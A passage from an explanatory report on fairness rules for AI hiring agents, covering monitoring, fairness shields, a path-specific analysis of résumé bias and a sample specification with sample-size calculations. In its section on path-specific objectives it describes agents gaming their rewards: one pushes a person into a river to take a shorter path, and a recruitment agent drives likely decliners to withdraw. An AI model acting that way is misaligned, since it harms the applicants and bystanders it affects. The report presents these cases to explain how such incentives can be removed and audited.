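Checking the running total every day also makes false alarms more likely. If each check uses the usual 5% significance level, a monitor that checks often enough will eventually flag a fair agent. Arcuschin and colleagues dealt with this in their paired tests by requiring stronger evidence at early checks and relaxing the threshold as data accumulated. Together with a rule for stopping tests that were unlikely to find an effect, this saved about a third of the work.

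A *shield* changes decisions before they take effect. The version in *Fairness Shields* (2024) guarantees that the gap will be within the limit after a fixed number of decisions, while overriding as few as possible. It selects which decisions to override using a known or learned forecast of future decisions, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the method. An employer that updates its agent would need a new forecast.

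The thesis also gives an example of how a running total can hide unequal treatment. In the first 1,000 decisions, the system accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B. A shield that counts the whole history can then let the system accept 50% of group A and 72% of group B in the next 1,000. If each group is the same size in both periods, the overall rates of 50% and 53.5% look fair, even though group B applicants were about twice as likely to be accepted in the second period as in the first.

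Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler version that overrides decisions at random, more often as the gap grows. In the long run, removing a gap g between two groups completely requires overriding a share

g / (1 + g)

of the decisions that widen the gap. Take the lender that approves 620 of 1,000 people in group A and 480 of 1,000 in group B. The gap is 0.14, so the share is 0.14 / 1.14, or 12.3%. The shield refuses 76 people in group A whom the lender would have approved, and approves 64 in group B whom it would have refused. Both groups end up at 544.

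The guarantees are weaker in the short run. In the simplest case, with a single series of decisions and a tolerance of ten points on either side, the general formula guarantees a 95% chance of being within the limit only after about 11,800 decisions. Cano and colleagues can calculate the exact chances for the early decisions, but only if they know how often the system's answer is yes.

The bigger practical objection is that the shield picks the 76 people without regard to their qualifications. It also openly uses each person's group to change an individual decision, which would probably be disparate treatment in American hiring. An employer that instead monitors the gap and investigates its cause avoids both problems, but acts later. A regulator or auditor can also run a monitor on records the employer supplies, whereas only the employer can run a shield.

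### Rules on the route of influence

A rule can also specify how an attribute may affect a decision. For example, an employer might accept that sex affects scores through years of experience but not through names. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built a test for rules of this kind. They split the effect of an attribute on a résumé's score into three parts:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

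Yu and colleagues counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. A test that changes only the name can't separate the effects of qualifications from those of proxies, because it leaves out how men's and women's careers differ. So they used US population statistics to create 60,884 fictional résumés for five occupations, in which experience, education, names and states vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do in reality. Four language models and four models that read images scored the résumés from 0 to 100.

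In 53 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, attribute and résumé format, the attribute affected scores through both qualifications and proxies. In 6, the direct and indirect effects ran in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out, so an audit of average scores would have found no effect. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé didn't state or show the attribute. A model can't respond to something absent from its input, so this effect must have come from résumé details that the analysis didn't fully capture. The researchers merged categories for variables with many values to make their estimates stable. If they merged first names this way, a model could still infer sex from differences between names in the same category. Some of what they call direct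 discrimination may therefore be proxy discrimination that their measures missed.

The split also depends on assumptions, such as surnames depending only on race. Nobody has yet tested whether the method recovers a bias that researchers planted. Someone also has to decide what counts as a qualification. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have counted as one, even though the Supreme Court struck it down. An auditor can run the test without access to the model's workings, but the employer must first state which routes it permits.

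Agents also affect the people they assess, so they need a rule on a different route, the one from the agent's actions to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path beside a river earns 10, but a person blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path.

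Their *path-specific objective* scores each action as if it had no effect on the person's position:

score(a) = U(a, Z₀)

Here a is the action, U is the reward, and Z₀ is the position the person would have been in if the agent had taken a harmless default action. Pushing the person no longer raises the score, because the score is still calculated as if the short path were blocked, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, since it is free to respond to changes in the world.

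A penalty for pushing people would also work here, but Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for cases where nobody can write a good penalty, such as when an agent might influence its users' political views. Suppose a developer rewards a recruitment agent for the share of its chosen applicants who accept a job offer. The agent could raise that share by sending burdensome document requests to people who are likely to decline, so that they withdraw. If those people are often parents with little free time, the requests will exclude them without any recorded rejection. A path-specific objective would calculate the reward as if the same people had stayed in the process.

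The developer needs a causal model or simulator for this, because experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps. Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. In a simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Only the developer can check the training objective, but an auditor could build a sandbox in which driving applicants away would raise the agent's score, and see whether the agent drives them away.

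### A specification for a résumé-screening agent

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications a month from men and 500 from women, and its agent refers about half of all the applications to a human recruiter. The employer could write the following specification.

| Rule | The agent passes if | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| It opens only the application and the public register of professional licences | The logs show no other source, and neither do 1,000 test runs in which another source is available | Employer, or an auditor with the logs |
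| Dates of birth, collected for background checks, never reach the summary or ranking | Planted dates never appear there, and the software blocks any data with that label | Developer or employer, with an auditor planting the dates |
| Changing an applicant's sex and the details that reveal it doesn't change referrals by 3 points or more | The whole 95% interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3 points | Employer, or an auditor with a sandbox |
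| It doesn't give commuting distance or career gaps more weight than they deserve | The interval for excess reliance isn't entirely above zero | Employer, or an auditor with performance records |
| Men's and women's referral rates stay close | The gap is below 3 points, or an investigation finds a job-related reason | Employer, or a regulator with group data |
| Sex affects scores only through a published list of qualifications | The estimated effect through names and addresses is close to zero | Auditor, using a set of realistic résumés |
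| It gains nothing when applicants withdraw | The training reward ignores withdrawals that the agent caused | Developer |

If none of 1,000 test runs breaks the first rule, the employer can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below about 3 in 1,000, provided that the test runs resemble real ones.

The rule on changing an applicant's sex needs a larger test than many employers might expect. Suppose the agent gives different answers to the two versions in 10% of pairs. The employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, using the usual 5% level for false alarms. The number of pairs it needs is

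(1.96 + 0.842)² × q / d² = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

where q is the share of pairs that disagree and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Each pair takes two runs, so the test needs about 1,740. An agent that behaves more randomly needs a bigger test. If 30% of pairs disagree, the number rises to about 2,620.

Comparing the referral rates of real men and women takes far more people. With a referral rate p near 50%, the number needed in each group is

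(1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d² = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The paired test needs fewer applications because both versions of an application have the same qualifications, whereas real applicants' qualifications vary. This employer would wait almost nine months for 4,360 men and 4,360 women to apply, but it can run the paired test in the sandbox before the agent handles any real applications.

An agent can fail under the specification even when a conventional test finds no significant difference. With 870 pairs, the interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the measured difference. If the measured difference is 1.5 points, the interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6. That includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the true figure could still be above 3. The agent therefore fails until the employer collects more evidence. Even an agent with no true difference would pass with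 870 pairs only about 60% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the employer needs about 1,170 pairs.

In its contract with the developer, the employer should also settle who provides the sandbox and who pays for the runs. The employer will need to repeat the runs, because a new model or an extra tool can change what the agent finds out about applicants and how it uses that information.
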